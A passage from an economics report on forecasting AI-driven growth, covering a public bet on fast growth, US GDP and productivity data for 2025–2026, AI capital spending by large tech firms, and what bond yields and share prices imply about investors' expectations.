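which gives p = 20 percent. If all five cared only about expected winnings, the people who bet on fast growth would think the chance was above 20 percent, and Moll and Ho would think it was below. The bet therefore gives a limit on each person's belief and not an estimate of it. Moll considers even 10 percent growth extremely unlikely in that period, so Moll's own probability is presumably far below 20 percent.

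The calculation also assumes that a dollar is equally valuable whichever side wins. If the economy takes off, the winners may already be rich and have little use for more money. The stakes are indexed to consumer prices, but that only ensures that the winnings will buy the same amount of goods. If v is the value of a dollar with fast growth relative to its value without, the break-even probability becomes

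1 / (1 + 4v)

| Value of a dollar if growth is fast, relative to its value if not | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 71% |

Someone who expects fast growth to double their income might value each extra dollar half as much if it happens. They should then refuse the fast-growth side of the bet unless they think the chance of fast growth is above 33 percent. The other side becomes more attractive to them, because they would pay only if growth is fast, when each dollar matters less to them. Two people who both put the chance at 30 percent could take opposite sides if, under fast growth, a dollar would keep its full value for the one betting on it and lose half its value for the other.

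The odds therefore understate the chance of fast growth if the bettors expect to be much richer when it happens. A single year of 15 percent growth would bias the odds only slightly. If a bettor's income rose in line with GDP per person and the value of a dollar to them fell in proportion, the break-even probability would be only 22 percent. The bias is large for someone who owns AI shares or expects many more years of fast growth, and it reverses for someone who expects to lose their job to AI and need the money more.

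The terms add other complications. If MacAskill wins, Moll will give the $40,000 to a charity of MacAskill's choice that works on AI safety or similar risks, so the money's value depends on what that charity could still achieve by then. The bettors don't have to set any money aside, so they lose no interest while they wait. But payment depends on them keeping their word, and explosive growth could be chaotic and make a debt hard to collect. Some bettors may also value the publicity more than the money.

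The bet tests a narrow claim. The fast-growth side would lose even if the economy grew 12 percent a year from 2029, a rate within Amodei's range that would double the economy in about six years. It would also lose if explosive growth began in 2035. Anyone who thinks explosive growth is likely this century but unlikely by 2033 would therefore favor Moll's side at these odds.

The result will also be much more informative if the fast-growth side wins. Suppose one person gives fast growth a 30 percent chance and another gives it 2 percent. If it happens, the first person will have assigned 15 times as much probability to the outcome as the second. If it doesn't, the second person will have assigned only 1.4 times as much as the first, which is little reason to trust one of them over the other.

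### Judging forecasters without a track record

No forecaster has a record of predicting AI-driven growth of 15 or 30 percent a year, because it has never happened. An economist who forecast 2 percent every year for the past century would have done well on average without knowing anything about AI. Superforecasters have shown that their skill lasts from one year to the next, but mostly on political questions that resolved soon enough to be scored. That skill probably helps with the forecasts to 2030, but there is much less evidence that it helps with forecasts of growth in 2050.

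Surveys are better evidence of what informed people currently believe, how uncertain they are, and which assumptions divide them. They can also correct a false impression that nearly everyone in AI expects explosive growth, or that economists expect AI to stall. Karger and colleagues recorded exact forecasts with rules for scoring them, so researchers will be able to check the forecasts later.

Growth to 2030 will be a poor test of which group was right, since the four medians range only from 2.4 to 2.5 percent. Even in the rapid-progress scenario, economists and superforecasters differ by just 0.4 percentage points. The survey's questions about AI use should help show sooner which scenario is occurring. Economists expect people to use generative AI in 8 percent of working hours in 2030 if progress is slow and 24 percent if it is rapid, up from an estimated 3 percent in 2024. They expect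 AI to use 2.3 percent of US electricity in the slow scenario and 7.4 percent in the rapid one.

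## What output, investment and productivity data show so far

The US economy grew about 2.3 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, close to the 2.5 percent a year that the median economist surveyed by Karger and colleagues expects up to 2030. The clearest sign of AI in the official data so far is companies' spending on building it. Any gains from using it are still too small to detect.

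### Growth by quarter

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) reports quarterly growth as an annual rate, which is how much the economy would grow in a year if it kept up that quarter's pace. A rate of 4.3 percent means output rose about 1.1 percent in three months.

| Quarter | Earlier estimates | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | | 0.1% |
| Q2 2025 | | 4.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 4.4% | about 3.9% |
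| Q4 2025 | 1.4%, 0.7%, 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Q1 2026 | 2.0%, 1.6%, 2.1% | 2.5% |
| Q2 2026 | 1.5%, 1.5% | 2.2% |
| Q3 2026 | 3.4% | 4.3% |

The earlier estimates come from BEA's *GDP Price Index* (2026), and most of the latest ones come from Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. The 3.9 percent is calculated from the year-on-year changes in *Real Gross Domestic Product (GDPC1)* (2026), from the St. Louis Federal Reserve's FRED database. Growth averaged about 2.4 percent over the seven quarters, but a forecaster who looked only at the end of 2025 would have seen almost no growth.

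On 29 October, BEA estimated GDP growth in the third quarter of 2026 at 3.4 percent. Its *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised the estimate to 4.3 percent on 25 November, mainly because of new data on investment and consumer spending. The 0.9-point revision is larger than the 0.8 points that certainty of rapid AI progress would add to the median economist's growth forecast to 2030. This comparison somewhat exaggerates how much revisions could obscure AI's effect, because the revision raised the level of output by only about 0.2 percent and some errors cancel out over a year.

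President Trump alleged that the revision to third-quarter GDP growth was deliberate and called for an investigation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Calls for Probe After U.S. Q3 GDP Growth Revised to 4.3%* (2026). But the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) has revised its growth estimates for each of the last four quarters by 0.5 to 1.2 points since first publishing them, three up and one down. Its estimate based on incomes, which should in principle equal GDP, also shows growth of 4.4 percent. Another revision is due on 23 December, and older figures can change too. The September update covered every quarter from the start of 2021 to the start of 2026, according to BEA's *Information on 2026 Annual Updates*.

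Growth may already have slowed since the strong quarter. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A 3.4% GDP print hides a ‘haunted’ housing market*, reports that inflation-adjusted consumer spending stalled in September and again in October. Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP*, cites an estimate of 2.9 percent for fourth-quarter growth.

### Spending by the largest technology companies

Five companies account for most American spending on AI infrastructure. The table gives their capital expenditure in billions of dollars, which Wachter and Wachter (2026) compiled in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*. The 2026 column shows forecasts from the first half of the year, and several of the companies have since raised their plans.

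| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 132 | 200 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 180 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 | 175 |
| Meta | 31 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135 |
| Oracle | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 | 65 |
| **Total** | **155** | **150** | **226** | **381** | **755** |
| Relative to US GDP | 0.6% | – | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Relative to US private fixed investment | 3.3% | – | 4.3% | 7.1% | 13.7% |

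AI investment has passed the late-1990s peak in telecom network investment, about 1.5 percent of GDP, but is still far below the 7.3 percent that British railways reached in 1847. The AI percentages are approximate. The companies report worldwide spending, including Amazon's warehouses, but the table leaves out smaller builders. Elon Musk's xAI and four specialist data-centre companies spent about another $38 billion in 2025.

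Some of the increase reflects higher prices. In *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, Baker (2026) notes that prices of computers and related equipment, which used to fall, rose at a 13.1 percent annual rate in the third quarter. If they rose that much over a whole year, a 98 percent increase in spending would buy only about 75 percent more equipment.

### How a data centre enters GDP

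Statisticians add up GDP from what people, companies and governments spend:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP because the other terms already include them. If a company buys a $1 million server from Taiwan, investment and imports each rise by $1 million, and GDP does not change.

Suppose companies start building data centres, and spend 60 percent of the cost on imported chips and servers and the rest on American construction and equipment.

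| Year | Data-centre spending | Imports | Direct addition to GDP | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| 2 | 100 | 60 | 40 | +40 |
| 3 | 200 | 120 | 80 | +40 |
| 4 | 200 | 120 | 80 | 0 |
| 5 | 100 | 60 | 40 | −40 |

Only the changes in the last column affect growth. Companies build as much in year 4 as in year 3, so their spending adds nothing to growth. In year 5 they still spend $100 billion, but this is less than the year before, so it reduces growth. A build-out can therefore raise growth for a few years and then lower it, even if every data centre turns out to be useful.

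In the third quarter of 2026, investment in computers grew at a 37.4 percent annual rate and investment in software at 9.6 percent, by the first estimate (Rainey, 2026, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*). Trade subtracted 3.3 percentage points from growth (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy races ahead with 3.4% growth in third quarter*), partly because of imported chips. *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (Econbrowser, 2026) finds that, after the revision, AI-related investment and AI-related imports roughly cancelled out.

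When US companies buy imported AI equipment, investment rises along with imports, so the import figure alone does not show the effect on GDP. *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, overlooks the investment side. It reports an estimate that AI equipment imports took about 1.5 percentage points off US growth, and concludes that AI investment is holding the economy back.

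Kommersant also reports that importers were buying ahead of a tariff due on 4 December. Equipment still in a warehouse counts as inventories, which are part of investment, so stockpiling doesn't change GDP either. Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) attributes the main difference from the previous quarter to inventories, though it doesn't say how much of that was AI equipment.

Other estimates are positive. Wachter and Wachter cite an estimate by the consultancy Pantheon Macroeconomics that AI investment accounted for 0.4 percentage points, or about a fifth, of the 2.2 percent growth in the year to the end of 2025. PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) summarises a report that puts the share at around a third, or about 0.7 points at the same growth rate. The five companies forecast that their spending will rise by $374 billion in 2026, or 1.2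 percent of GDP. If 60 percent of that goes on imports, the contribution is similar, at about 0.5 points. This figure ignores price rises and building abroad, so it is probably too high. A reasonable range for the direct effect is from about zero to 0.7 points, depending on the period and on what counts as AI.

The boom may also raise growth indirectly. Builders spend their wages, and Baker argues that gains in share prices, driven largely by AI, account for much of the recent growth in consumption. This added consumption depends on share prices staying high.

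The accounting changes once a data centre opens. If a household buys a chatbot subscription that runs on it, consumption rises. If a law firm buys the same service, it is an input, and GDP rises only if the firm produces more. A firm that uses AI to do the same work with fewer people adds nothing to GDP until those people find other work. Most growth from using AI should therefore appear as higher productivity across the economy, and little of it as AI companies' revenue.

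### What the build-out displaces

Data centres compete with other projects for builders, equipment and loans. The first estimate showed housing investment falling at a 3.3 percent annual rate in the third quarter, which Rainey attributes to competition from data centres. Baker adds that investment in other structures has fallen since the start of 2025 and that businesses in several parts of the country can't find construction workers.

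The timing fits, but other causes are hard to rule out. Baker notes that deportations have also reduced the supply of builders. Higher interest rates hurt home building whatever their cause, and Baker doubts the common view that AI spending explains most of the past year's rise in bond yields. A better test would be to check whether construction wages have risen faster and home building has fallen further in the places with the most data centres.

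The 3.3 percent fall in home building has directly taken only about 0.1 percentage points off GDP growth so far, because home building is about 4 percent of the economy. But if the country has no spare builders, building a data centre means not building something else, such as a warehouse or a block of flats, and that loss offsets part of what the data centre adds to GDP. Estimates of what AI investment adds usually leave this out, so they are likely to be too high when workers are scarce.

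### Productivity and the use of AI

The usual measure of labour productivity is output per hour worked. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reported on 8 December that productivity grew at a 4.9 percent annual rate in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020. Output grew 4.9 percent while hours did not change. According to BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), the previous estimate of productivity growth was 3.6 percent, and nearly all of the revision came from higher output. Productivity grew 2.4 percent over the past year, up from the 2.1 percent in BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026).

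| Period | Growth in output per hour, a year |
|---|---|
| 1947 to 2026 | 2.2% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |

Productivity has grown much faster since 2019 than in the previous twelve years, but only about as fast as its average since 1947. The recent period began three years before ChatGPT was released, and it includes the pandemic. In March 2026 BLS lowered its estimates of hours worked for six quarters in 2024 and 2025 but left its output estimates unchanged, which helped raise average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 percent.

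Over the past year, productivity fell 0.1 percent in manufacturing but rose 5.0 percent among nonfinancial corporations. The 5.0 percent figure is preliminary, and BLS doesn't estimate how much of the increase is due to AI.

Mutikani (2026), in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, suggests that the productivity surge could explain why employers added only 63,000 jobs a month in the third quarter despite strong growth. This explanation nearly restates the data, because productivity is output divided by hours. AI could explain why companies needed so few extra hours, but so could a shortage of workers. Mutikani also reports that economists and policymakers expect significant productivity gains from AI spending, which implies they think most of the gains are still to come.

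Studies of workers allow a rough estimate of the gain so far. Korinek and colleagues estimate that people used AI for about 1.4 percent of all human tasks in mid-2026, and the early experiments that Acemoglu used found an average saving of 27 percent of labour costs. With labour's share of income at 60 percent, the total gain is

0.6 × 1.4% × 27% = 0.23%

This is the total gain since AI tools arrived, so the effect on growth in any one year is smaller. If every user became four times as productive, as Anthropic's engineers reported, the saving would be 75 percent and the total gain about 0.6 percent. Productivity is now about 5 percent higher than it would be if it had kept growing at its 2007–2019 rate. Even this generous estimate would explain only about a tenth of that difference.

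The inputs to this calculation are poor. One estimate found that generative AI was used for 3 percent of working hours in 2024, but two years later Korinek and colleagues found it was used for half that share of tasks. Surveys may count both an occasional question and an agent that works all night as "use", and they ask people to guess how much faster they work with AI. Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't can also mislead, since well-run firms may adopt it first. Saved time raises output only if people use it productively.

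Official data also miss free services and the know-how behind the productivity J-curve. BEA and BLS jointly publish a more detailed breakdown of growth by industry, but the edition released in April (BEA, 2026) covers only the years up to 2024.

### Why the same data fit very different futures

Wachter and Wachter tried to infer AI's future effect from investment alone. In their model, the capital a company wants rises in proportion to its productivity, so a surge in investment shows how much more productive the company thinks AI has become. Planned spending up to 2027 implies that productivity in the AI sector has risen about 2.7-fold. That adds 5 percentage points to total GDP growth by 2030.

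They then assume a 50 percent chance of another jump of the same size in each of two years. With no further jumps, AI makes up 8 percent of the economy in 2030. With two, productivity in the sector is about twenty times its original level, AI makes up 39 percent of the economy, and GDP growth up to 2030 is 58 percentage points higher. If the jumps are independent, each of these two outcomes has a 25 percent probability.

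The investment data determine only the size of the first jump. Wachter and Wachter chose the 50 percent chances to represent the greatest possible uncertainty, so most of the range from 5 to 58 points comes from that assumption. Even the first jump depends on the companies being right about what they will earn. Someone applying the same reasoning to British railways in 1846 would have inferred profits that the railways never earned.

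The Anthropic Institute's scenarios show how long modest and extreme paths can look alike. The table starts with AI's 1.4 percent share of tasks in mid-2026 and raises it by 35, 85 or 140 percent a year, the average rates needed to reach each scenario's 2030 figure. It applies the same 27 percent saving throughout.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks done with AI, mid-2027 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 3.4% |
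| Mid-2028 | 2.6% | 4.8% | 8.1% |
| Mid-2029 | 3.4% | 8.9% | 19.4% |
| Points added to growth, year to mid-2027 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Year to mid-2028 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Year to mid-2029 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.8 |

In the first year, growth on the modest and extreme paths differs by about 0.2 points. That is less than the 0.3 points by which BLS has just revised its estimate of productivity growth over the past year, within about a month. The gap grows to about 0.7 points in the second year, which a recession could still hide, and to 1.7 points in the third, which would be hard to miss. In the extreme scenario, AI also saves more labour on each task and attracts more investment, so the paths could separate somewhat sooner.

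We should therefore expect muted effects in 2026 whether AI never matters much or is in the early part of a steep path. These muted effects count against forecasts that output would be surging by now, and they make GATE's default result of 23 percent world growth in 2027 even less plausible.

### Which series would separate them, and when

| Series | Latest figure | What a steep path would show | When |
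|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work done with AI | About 1.4% of tasks, mid-2026 | Above 3% by mid-2027 and 8% by mid-2028 | Late 2027 |
| Output per hour, over a year | 2.4% | Well above 3% for two years or more | 2028–2029 |
| Labour's share of business output | 52.7% | A fall of several points within two or three years | 2028–2029 |
| TFP by industry | Accounts end in 2024 | Faster growth in industries that use AI as well as those that make it | About spring 2029, for 2027 |
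| GDP growth after data-centre spending levels off | Not yet observable | Growth stays high without help from construction | Unknown |

Growth of 3 percent in output per hour is a useful threshold because the internet boom came close to it without leading to explosive growth. The BLS is due to publish its next figures on 4 February 2027, but one quarter of data won't be enough to draw a conclusion.

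Labour's share of output is at its lowest since the series began in 1947. Models of automation predict such a fall, but it is weak evidence on its own because profits also rise and fall with the business cycle. Labour's share falls far more in the extreme scenario than in the modest one, so a continued fall would be much more informative than one record low.

A levelling-off in data-centre spending would provide the clearest test of whether growth is coming from using AI or from building data centres, because construction would no longer add directly to growth. If output per hour kept accelerating, the gains would probably be coming from the use of AI, but if growth fell back to 2 percent, much of the earlier strength had probably come from construction. Neither result would be much evidence about the effects of AI that arrives later. Ordinary productivity growth up to 2029 would be strong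 evidence against the extreme scenario, but it would hardly affect a forecast in which AGI arrives in 2035 and growth takes off only after that.

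## What interest rates and company valuations imply about growth

Output data so far are consistent with very different futures, but long-term interest rates and share prices depend partly on what investors expect to happen years from now. Investors lose money when they are wrong, so they have a reason to study AI and act on their conclusions. If most of them came to expect explosive growth, long-term interest rates should rise well before output does. Government bonds are better evidence than shares because their payments don't depend on which AI companies succeed.

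### Why faster growth should raise interest rates

Suppose someone can either spend a dollar now or lend it for a year at a real interest rate r, which is the rate after subtracting expected inflation. Next year's dollar may be worth less to them than today's for several reasons:

- They are impatient, which lowers its value by ρ a year.
- They may not be alive to spend it. For the whole economy, the relevant risk is human extinction, with a probability of δ a year.
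- They may be richer by then, so an extra dollar will matter less. If their consumption grows by g, the dollar's value falls by roughly γ × g. The curvature γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1, someone twice as rich values an extra dollar half as much.

With consumption of C today, a dollar now is worth C^(−γ). Spending and lending are equally attractive when

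C^(−γ) = (1 − ρ) × (1 − δ) × (1 + r) × [C × (1 + g)]^(−γ)

For small percentages, this simplifies to

r = ρ + δ + γ × g

If the interest rate were lower than this, people would want to borrow against their future income and few would want to lend, so the rate would rise. The table assumes impatience of 1 percent a year and no risk of extinction.

| Curvature γ | Real interest rate at 2% growth | Real interest rate at 10% growth |
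|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 6% |
| 1 | 3% | 11% |
| 2 | 5% | 21% |

An extinction risk of 1 percent a year would add 1 percentage point to every figure. High real rates could therefore mean that investors expect AI to make everyone rich or to kill everyone.

A bond's yield is roughly the average interest rate expected over its life. If γ is 1 and everyone expects five years of 2 percent growth followed by five years of 10 percent, a 10-year bond should yield about 7 percent after inflation. If everyone expects the acceleration to begin in year 11, the 10-year yield stays at 3 percent, and only longer bonds reflect the expected acceleration.

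All of this assumes that investors know how fast the economy will grow. Suppose instead that there is a probability p that an extra dollar will be worth almost nothing when a bond repays in T years, because people are either extremely rich or dead. The bond is then valuable only in the other futures. Its price falls by a fraction p, and its yield rises by

−ln(1 − p) / T

| Chance that money becomes almost worthless | Rise in 10-year yield | Rise in 30-year yield |
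|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 30% | 3.6 points | 1.2 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

A 10 percent chance of explosive growth within 30 years would therefore raise the 30-year yield by less than half a point, and ordinary economic news could easily mask a rise that small. Low yields are strong evidence that investors don't confidently expect explosive growth soon, but weak evidence that they rule it out.

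### Evidence from past interest rates

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) shows that growth raises real interest rates in most standard models, including those with overlapping generations and those where people can't insure against losing their income. According to the paper, rates need not rise if people care only about how their consumption compares with other people's, or if new goods keep an extra dollar valuable however rich people become. Uncertainty can also lower rates, because people save more when they fear their own income may fall.

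To test the theory, Chow and colleagues used inflation-linked bonds, whose yields directly measure real interest rates. Most earlier researchers had used ordinary bonds and estimated expected inflation from past inflation, but such estimates can be badly wrong when inflation is changing. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real yields tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. These observations overlap heavily. The British data run from 1985 to 2022, so they contain fewer than two separate 20-year periods.

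Using professional forecasts for 89 countries, Chow and colleagues found that real interest rates were higher where forecasters expected faster growth over the next ten years, and tended to rise when those expectations rose. Rates also rose after bursts of valuable patents that should have raised expected growth. They focused on long-term rates because the relationship reverses over shorter periods, when a central bank slows the economy by raising rates.

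The evidence supports the direction of the link, but none of these countries had long-run growth forecasts close to 30 percent. Chow and colleagues calculate that 30 percent growth would imply a real interest rate of 31 percent if γ is 1. That figure is an extrapolation from the formula, which has not been tested in any country with growth forecasts that high.

In an earlier online post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive in that time or investors were radically underestimating it. The arithmetic for uncertain growth allows a third possibility, that investors gave transformative AI a modest chance, which hardly affected yields. In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (March 2026), Halperin was still discussing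 why interest rates didn't reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations.

### Bond yields when companies release new models

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, found that yields on long-term US government bonds fell around the release of major AI models. If AI news raises expected growth, yields should rise at these times. The paper's July 2026 update covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and were still lower six weeks later.

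Andrews and Farboodi used the forecasting site Metaculus to separate releases that were good news about AI progress from those that were not. The median forecast date for the arrival of general AI moved earlier at 17 releases and later at 13. The falls in yields were concentrated around the 17, and yields did not rise around the other 13. This may be because even the disappointing releases were mildly good news on other Metaculus questions, such as whether human-level AI would exist before 2040.

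Andrews and Farboodi checked whether chance could explain the falls by repeating the analysis with thousands of sets of random dates. For 10-year bonds, fewer than 1 percent of these sets produced a change as extreme as the real one over the 15 trading days on either side of a release. This result remained significant after they corrected for testing many kinds of bonds, but the result for 30 trading days on either side did not. The longer windows also overlap so much that an average trading day falls within about two of them. Andrews and Farboodi use regressions to try to separate the effects of the releases, but this can't fully remove the effects of other news.

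If γ is 2, the simple formula turns a fall of 0.1 points in yields into a fall of 0.05 points in expected annual growth. Andrews and Farboodi's own estimate is 0.049 points for an average release. The fall could also mean that investors now see a smaller chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or an economy with no scarcity. It seems odd that a better model would make investors expect slower growth, so economists have suggested other explanations:

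- AI may enrich people who own shares while reducing the expected income of those who buy safe bonds, so the bond buyers save more.
- The gains may go to wealthy households that save most of their income and want somewhere safe to put it.
- Faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, question the pessimistic interpretation of the falls, and Andrews and Farboodi cite this explanation from their work.

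The type of model may matter too. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), by the economist Björkegren, reports that yields rose around releases of models that anyone can download and fell around releases of models that companies keep private.

Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take transformative AI seriously, but the falls in yields don't show whether investors expect it to raise growth. Under the alternative explanations for the falls, good news about AI can raise expected growth while lowering yields. If that is right, low yields are not good evidence that investors expect little from AI.

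### Why yields rose in 2026

The yield on 10-year US government bonds reached 5.34 percent around the start of October 2026, its highest since 2002, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). It closed at 5.01 percent on 4 December, 0.90 percentage points higher than a year before, according to Vizer's *10-Year Treasury Yield History* (2026). A rise in the real yield, to 2.90 percent, accounted for all of that increase, while the inflation rate implied by bond prices fell slightly.

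**Inflation.** Phillips (2026) reports in *Why the surge in bond yields could be a positive* that real yields accounted for 0.66 points of a 0.72-point rise in the five-year yield in the month to 25 September. This suggests that investors were not demanding compensation for higher inflation, although war with Iran had pushed up oil prices. But inflation can also raise real yields if investors expect the Federal Reserve to fight it with higher interest rates. In *AI Financing Needs Do Not Override Cyclical Drivers of Yield*, the bond investment firm PIMCO attributes the rise in yields since late February mainly to changing expectations about policy.

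**Deficits.** The US government was on course to borrow about $1.9 trillion in 2026, or 6 percent of GDP, according to Robertson's *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (2026). When the government borrows more, investors have to buy more bonds, and they may also demand extra return for the risk that the debt gets out of control. But deficits were already large before 2026, so they explain a new rise in yields only if investors have become more worried about them.

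**AI borrowing.** Large technology companies also compete for investors' money. Robertson reports that companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August 2026, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. At that pace they would issue about $350 billion for the full year, less than a fifth of the government's deficit. Brooks (2026), in *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?*, adds that in early 2026 American companies outside finance were still saving more than they invested. In the early 2000s, by contrast, they had become net borrowers.

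AI companies' bonds may not compete closely with government bonds either. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) argues that AI companies' borrowing affects government yields most when investors see the two kinds of bond as near substitutes. The extra yield on many of the companies' bonds has risen towards that of ordinary corporate debt, making them less like government bonds.

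Strategists at the Dutch bank ING estimate that AI explains about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields, The News International reports. They still consider inflation and deficits the main causes. They attribute about 70 percent of AI's effect to expectations of faster productivity growth and 25 percent to AI companies' borrowing. If the same shares applied to the 0.90-point rise over the past year, growth expectations would account for about 0.13 points of it. At a γ of 1, investors would have raised their forecast of annual growth by only that much. ING calls the link between real rates and the productivity revolution "seemingly tenuous", though it is confident that one exists.

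Some forecasters have raised their growth forecasts by more. The National (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs now expects long-run US growth of 2.5 percent, up from 1.75 percent before the pandemic, partly because of AI. If γ is 1 and investors made the same revision, real rates would rise by 0.75 percentage points. According to Reuters, Barclays and the Institute of International Finance expect AI to raise the neutral real rate (r*), the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed.

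In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) tested whether such news could explain why many estimates of the neutral interest rate rose by about 1 percentage point between 2020 and 2025. Each of four estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points over the three-day periods around AI news. News about government budgets explained about 20 percent of the rise, even with a generous list of events, and days around Federal Reserve meetings explained none of it. Christensen and Rudebusch call the rise a puzzle.

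The study's data end before the 2026 surge, and a three-day window may be too short if investors learn about AI gradually from their own work or from company results. But anyone who claims that growth expectations account for most of the rise in yields now has to explain why yields fell on the days when AI news came out.

AI shares sold off in early November 2026 as investors feared tighter rules on data centres after the US midterm elections. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, argues that long-term yields should have fallen that week if AI had been pushing them up. But the 10-year yield that investors expected ten years later, as implied by bond prices, did not fall. Brooks concludes that yields are high because of deficits.

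The test is too weak to reject ING's estimate. If AI accounted for a fifth of a 0.90-point rise, it added 0.18 points over a year, and reversing a quarter of that would lower yields by less than 0.05 points. The 10-year yield rose 0.13 points in one day in early December, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *10-Year Treasury Yield Climbs to 5.06%, Resetting Borrowing Costs* (2026). News that employers had added 165,000 jobs, when forecasters expected 70,000, also raised yields that week. But Brooks has good evidence against the stronger claim that AI caused most of the rise.

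Federal Reserve officials disagree about whether AI will raise or lower interest rates. Christensen and Rudebusch report that Michael Barr, a governor, modestly raised an estimate of the neutral rate because of higher productivity. Kevin Warsh, the chair, expects AI to lower costs and inflation, which would allow lower interest rates. If investors expect the Federal Reserve to act on Warsh's view, they could forecast faster growth without demanding higher yields for the next few years.

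Even if growth expectations caused the entire 0.90-point rise, investors would have raised their forecast of annual growth by only 0.9 points at a γ of 1, or 0.45 points at a γ of 2. The same rise could instead mean that they have come to see about a 9 percent chance that money will be almost worthless within ten years. Bond yields therefore don't show that investors expect double-digit growth in the next decade, but they are consistent with investors seeing a small chance of it.

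### What companies' spending implies

Companies building AI may know more about it than bond investors do, so their spending is another clue to future growth. Wachter and Wachter's calculation of a 2.7-fold jump in AI-sector productivity starts with the $155 billion that the five largest spenders invested in 2022. If that spending only replaced worn-out equipment, and a quarter of the equipment wears out each year, these companies owned about $620 billion of equipment.

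Now suppose that higher productivity makes them want x times as much equipment, which they buy at once. Over four years they have to replace what wears out in the first year, buy the extra equipment, and then replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years. Their total spending is

620 × [0.25 + (x − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × x]

Wachter and Wachter put actual and projected spending from 2024 to 2027 at $2,452 billion, which gives x = 2.69. In their model, desired equipment rises in proportion to productivity, so x is also the productivity jump. This large jump adds only 5 percentage points to GDP by 2030 because the AI sector produced only about 3 percent of output before the boom. The gain is about 20 points with one further jump and 58 with two.

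These estimates assume that companies invest rationally. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that managers may be caught up in a bubble, or that companies may be racing to win a market that can't support them all. To test the second possibility, they repeat the calculation as if each company expected to be the only survivor. The implied productivity jump is still large for every company, at 2-fold for Amazon, 3.1-fold for Alphabet, 3.6-fold for Microsoft and 6.1-fold for Oracle.

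This shows that the result doesn't come from adding up five companies' plans, but the companies could still be wrong. If they are all building for the same customers, their forecasts can't all come true. If future demand justifies only half of the $2,452 billion, the same formula gives a productivity jump of 1.56 instead of 2.69, and the addition to GDP falls from 5 points to less than 2.

Companies may also invest to protect their existing business. A search company that expects rivals' AI to take its customers may spend heavily on its own AI, even if total output hardly changes. This investment would be rational, but the formula would count it as a gain in productivity.

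The error could also go the other way, because cautious managers may invest too little and a monopolist may hold back to keep prices high. The 2027 estimate is also uncertain, because none of the five companies had given formal guidance for that year. If they spend only as much in 2027 as they forecast for 2026, the increase is 2.4-fold.

Even a jump of 2.7 is far below what some people in AI predict. Wachter and Wachter interpret Dario Amodei's description of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" as equivalent to 300 million extra workers. To match those workers' output, the AI sector would have to grow about 22-fold from its 2027 level, which would take three more jumps of the same size. Current spending is consistent with companies hoping for such an outcome but is not evidence that they expect it.

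### Why faster growth need not raise share prices

Share prices might seem a better guide to expected growth than bond yields, because faster growth usually means higher profits. A simple formula shows why they can mislead. Suppose a company will pay a dividend of D next year, its dividends then grow by g a year forever, and investors require a return of r. The share price is the sum of all future dividends, each discounted by r:

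price = D/(1 + r) + D(1 + g)/(1 + r)² + … = D / (r − g)

If the dividend D is $1, the required return r is 7 percent and dividend growth g is 2 percent, the share price is $20. If g rises to 10 percent and r stays the same, the sum of discounted dividends is infinite. But r would also rise, because investors who expect to be richer require a higher return. By the interest-rate formula, 8 percentage points of extra growth raise r by 8 × γ points.

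| | Growth of dividends | Required return | Share price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the news | 2% | 7% | $20 |
| After, γ = 0.5 | 10% | 11% | $100 |
| After, γ = 1 | 10% | 15% | $20 |
| After, γ = 2 | 10% | 23% | $7.70 |
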